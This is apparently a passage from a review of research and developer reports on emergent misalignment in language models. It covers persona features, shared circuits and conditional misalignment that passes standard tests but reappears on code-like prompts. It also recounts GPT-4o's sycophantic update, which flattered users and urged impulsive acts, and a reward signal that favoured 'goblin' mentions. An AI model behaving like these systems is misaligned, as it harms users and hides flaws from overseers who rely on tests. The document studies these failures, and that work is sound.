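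They also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and that model did not show the effect on the same questions. This suggested the flaws in the code mattered less than what they implied about the character who wrote it.

Other teams have reproduced the result. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights, on the same 6,000 examples and found that 29.5% of its answers were misaligned. But the two rates can't be compared directly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates depend heavily on the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight models and thirteen training datasets on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination,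 and found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. When they trained on the same prompts with good answers, the effect nearly vanished, which is strong evidence that the bad answers cause it.

#### The persona explanation

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the learned mechanism. They ranked the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder by how much each feature's activity in GPT-4o rose after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering (adding a feature's pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it) and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

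The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them less common. Several other features were related to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes such outputs more likely and so lowers the loss, but the model also picks up the character's other habits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports that training on bad advice also weakens a feature linked to the model's usual helpful manner. Restoring that feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the paper's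 misaligned models.

These experiments show that the features can control the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through those features, because a strong enough push toward helpfulness might overcome misalignment whatever its cause. In a test closer to a prediction, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the model still gave no misaligned answers in the standard test. Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

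Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for specific components in three versions of a much smaller model, one fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. They found five important attention heads in each version, and three of these were the same in all versions. Replacing the five heads' outputs with those from the model before fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version and from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, and some misalignment remained in both versions after the replacement, so other parts of the model must contribute.

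#### Rival explanations

Domingues and colleagues describe the cause as contested. Besides personas, proposed causes include the intent implied by the training data and properties of the training process. The evidence for each comes from a different mix of models and datasets, so the proposals are hard to test against each other.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they recorded a model's activations on the future training prompts and on hundreds of test prompts, then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the training average. After fine-tuning, test prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero for the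 same models without the fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict which prompts would be affected.

Li and colleagues also changed only the format of the training data, rewriting medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. The misalignment rate was significantly lower, by 52.5% on average, when the same content was written as code rather than advice. In another test, they took the activation direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, so a single internal direction can't explain every case.

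Their argument against personas is less convincing. They instructed models to act evil and found almost no correlation, on average, between distance and harm. But that average combines correlations from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model the correlation was as strong as after fine-tuning. The main figure of −0.73 also somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged prompts in groups and reported the layer that worked best, although many layers gave similar results. Distance predicts where harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on careless-looking code should produce malice. A persona that the model adopts only near its training data would fit most of their results.

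*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) supports that possibility. It describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to answer in the form of a Python string, as in the coding data. Models trained on the educational requests had seemed safe in 2025, but at least GPT-4.1 also misbehaved after this training when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. So the original comparison had shown that the stated purpose changes when misalignment appears, not that it prevents misalignment.

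### Developers' accounts of deployed models

A developer investigating its own product has access to the training records, but it usually has to act quickly and has rarely planned an experiment. For example, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

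OpenAI traced the problem mainly to the objective. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the primary reward signal. The general risk was known from earlier research showing that people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests did not catch the behaviour. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in trials liked it.

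Withdrawing the update was a kind of intervention, and it shows that something in the update caused the problem, but not which part. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. According to TechYes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, OpenAI said only that these changes could have partly led to the problem. OpenAI came up with this explanation after the failure, and it is plausible but only partly tested. A firmer answer would require training versions of the model with each change left out.

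In the best-documented case of 2026, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures far too often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the company found the mentions were especially common when users selected a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. Investigators then examined answers from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for outputs that score well. They found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers that did not.

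The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread to other answers. According to OpenAI, later training can reinforce a rewarded habit elsewhere, particularly if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data. *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking used fewer creature words after the company retired the personality in March. Their use rose again in GPT-5.5, even though it never had the personality, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words.

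This explanation is better supported than the one for flattery, because the investigators measured the reward's bias directly. The goblins' return in GPT-5.5 also fits the claim that training had spread the habit beyond one set of instructions. How it spread is less certain. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so a later fall in goblins would not show how much each had contributed.

Such accounts may become more common. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for investigating and disclosing unexpected behaviour, and the company published six reports with it.

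### Fixes with and without explanations

Several of these fixes required little explanation of the failure. OpenAI stopped the flattery by going back to the previous model, and to do that it only had to know that the update was to blame. Adversarial training came before the theory of non-robust features. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a developer could have tried this without knowing about the toxic persona.

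Other fixes depended on finding a cause. Developers would have no reason to balance the backgrounds of cow photographs unless they suspected that the model was relying on the grass, and OpenAI had to find the reward for goblins before it could remove it. Both explanations concern the data or the objective, which developers can change directly. Explanations of internal mechanisms have also led to fixes in experiments, such as restoring the helpful-assistant feature. Kalai and colleagues used their explanation to propose a change in how benchmarks score answers, and a training experiment could test how well it works.

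A fix that nobody can explain is also harder to trust. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned model on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation, far more than the 120 that had seemed to be enough. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the insecure code. A developer would have had little reason to try such a prompt unless they suspected that the misaligned behaviour was tied to the context in which it was trained.
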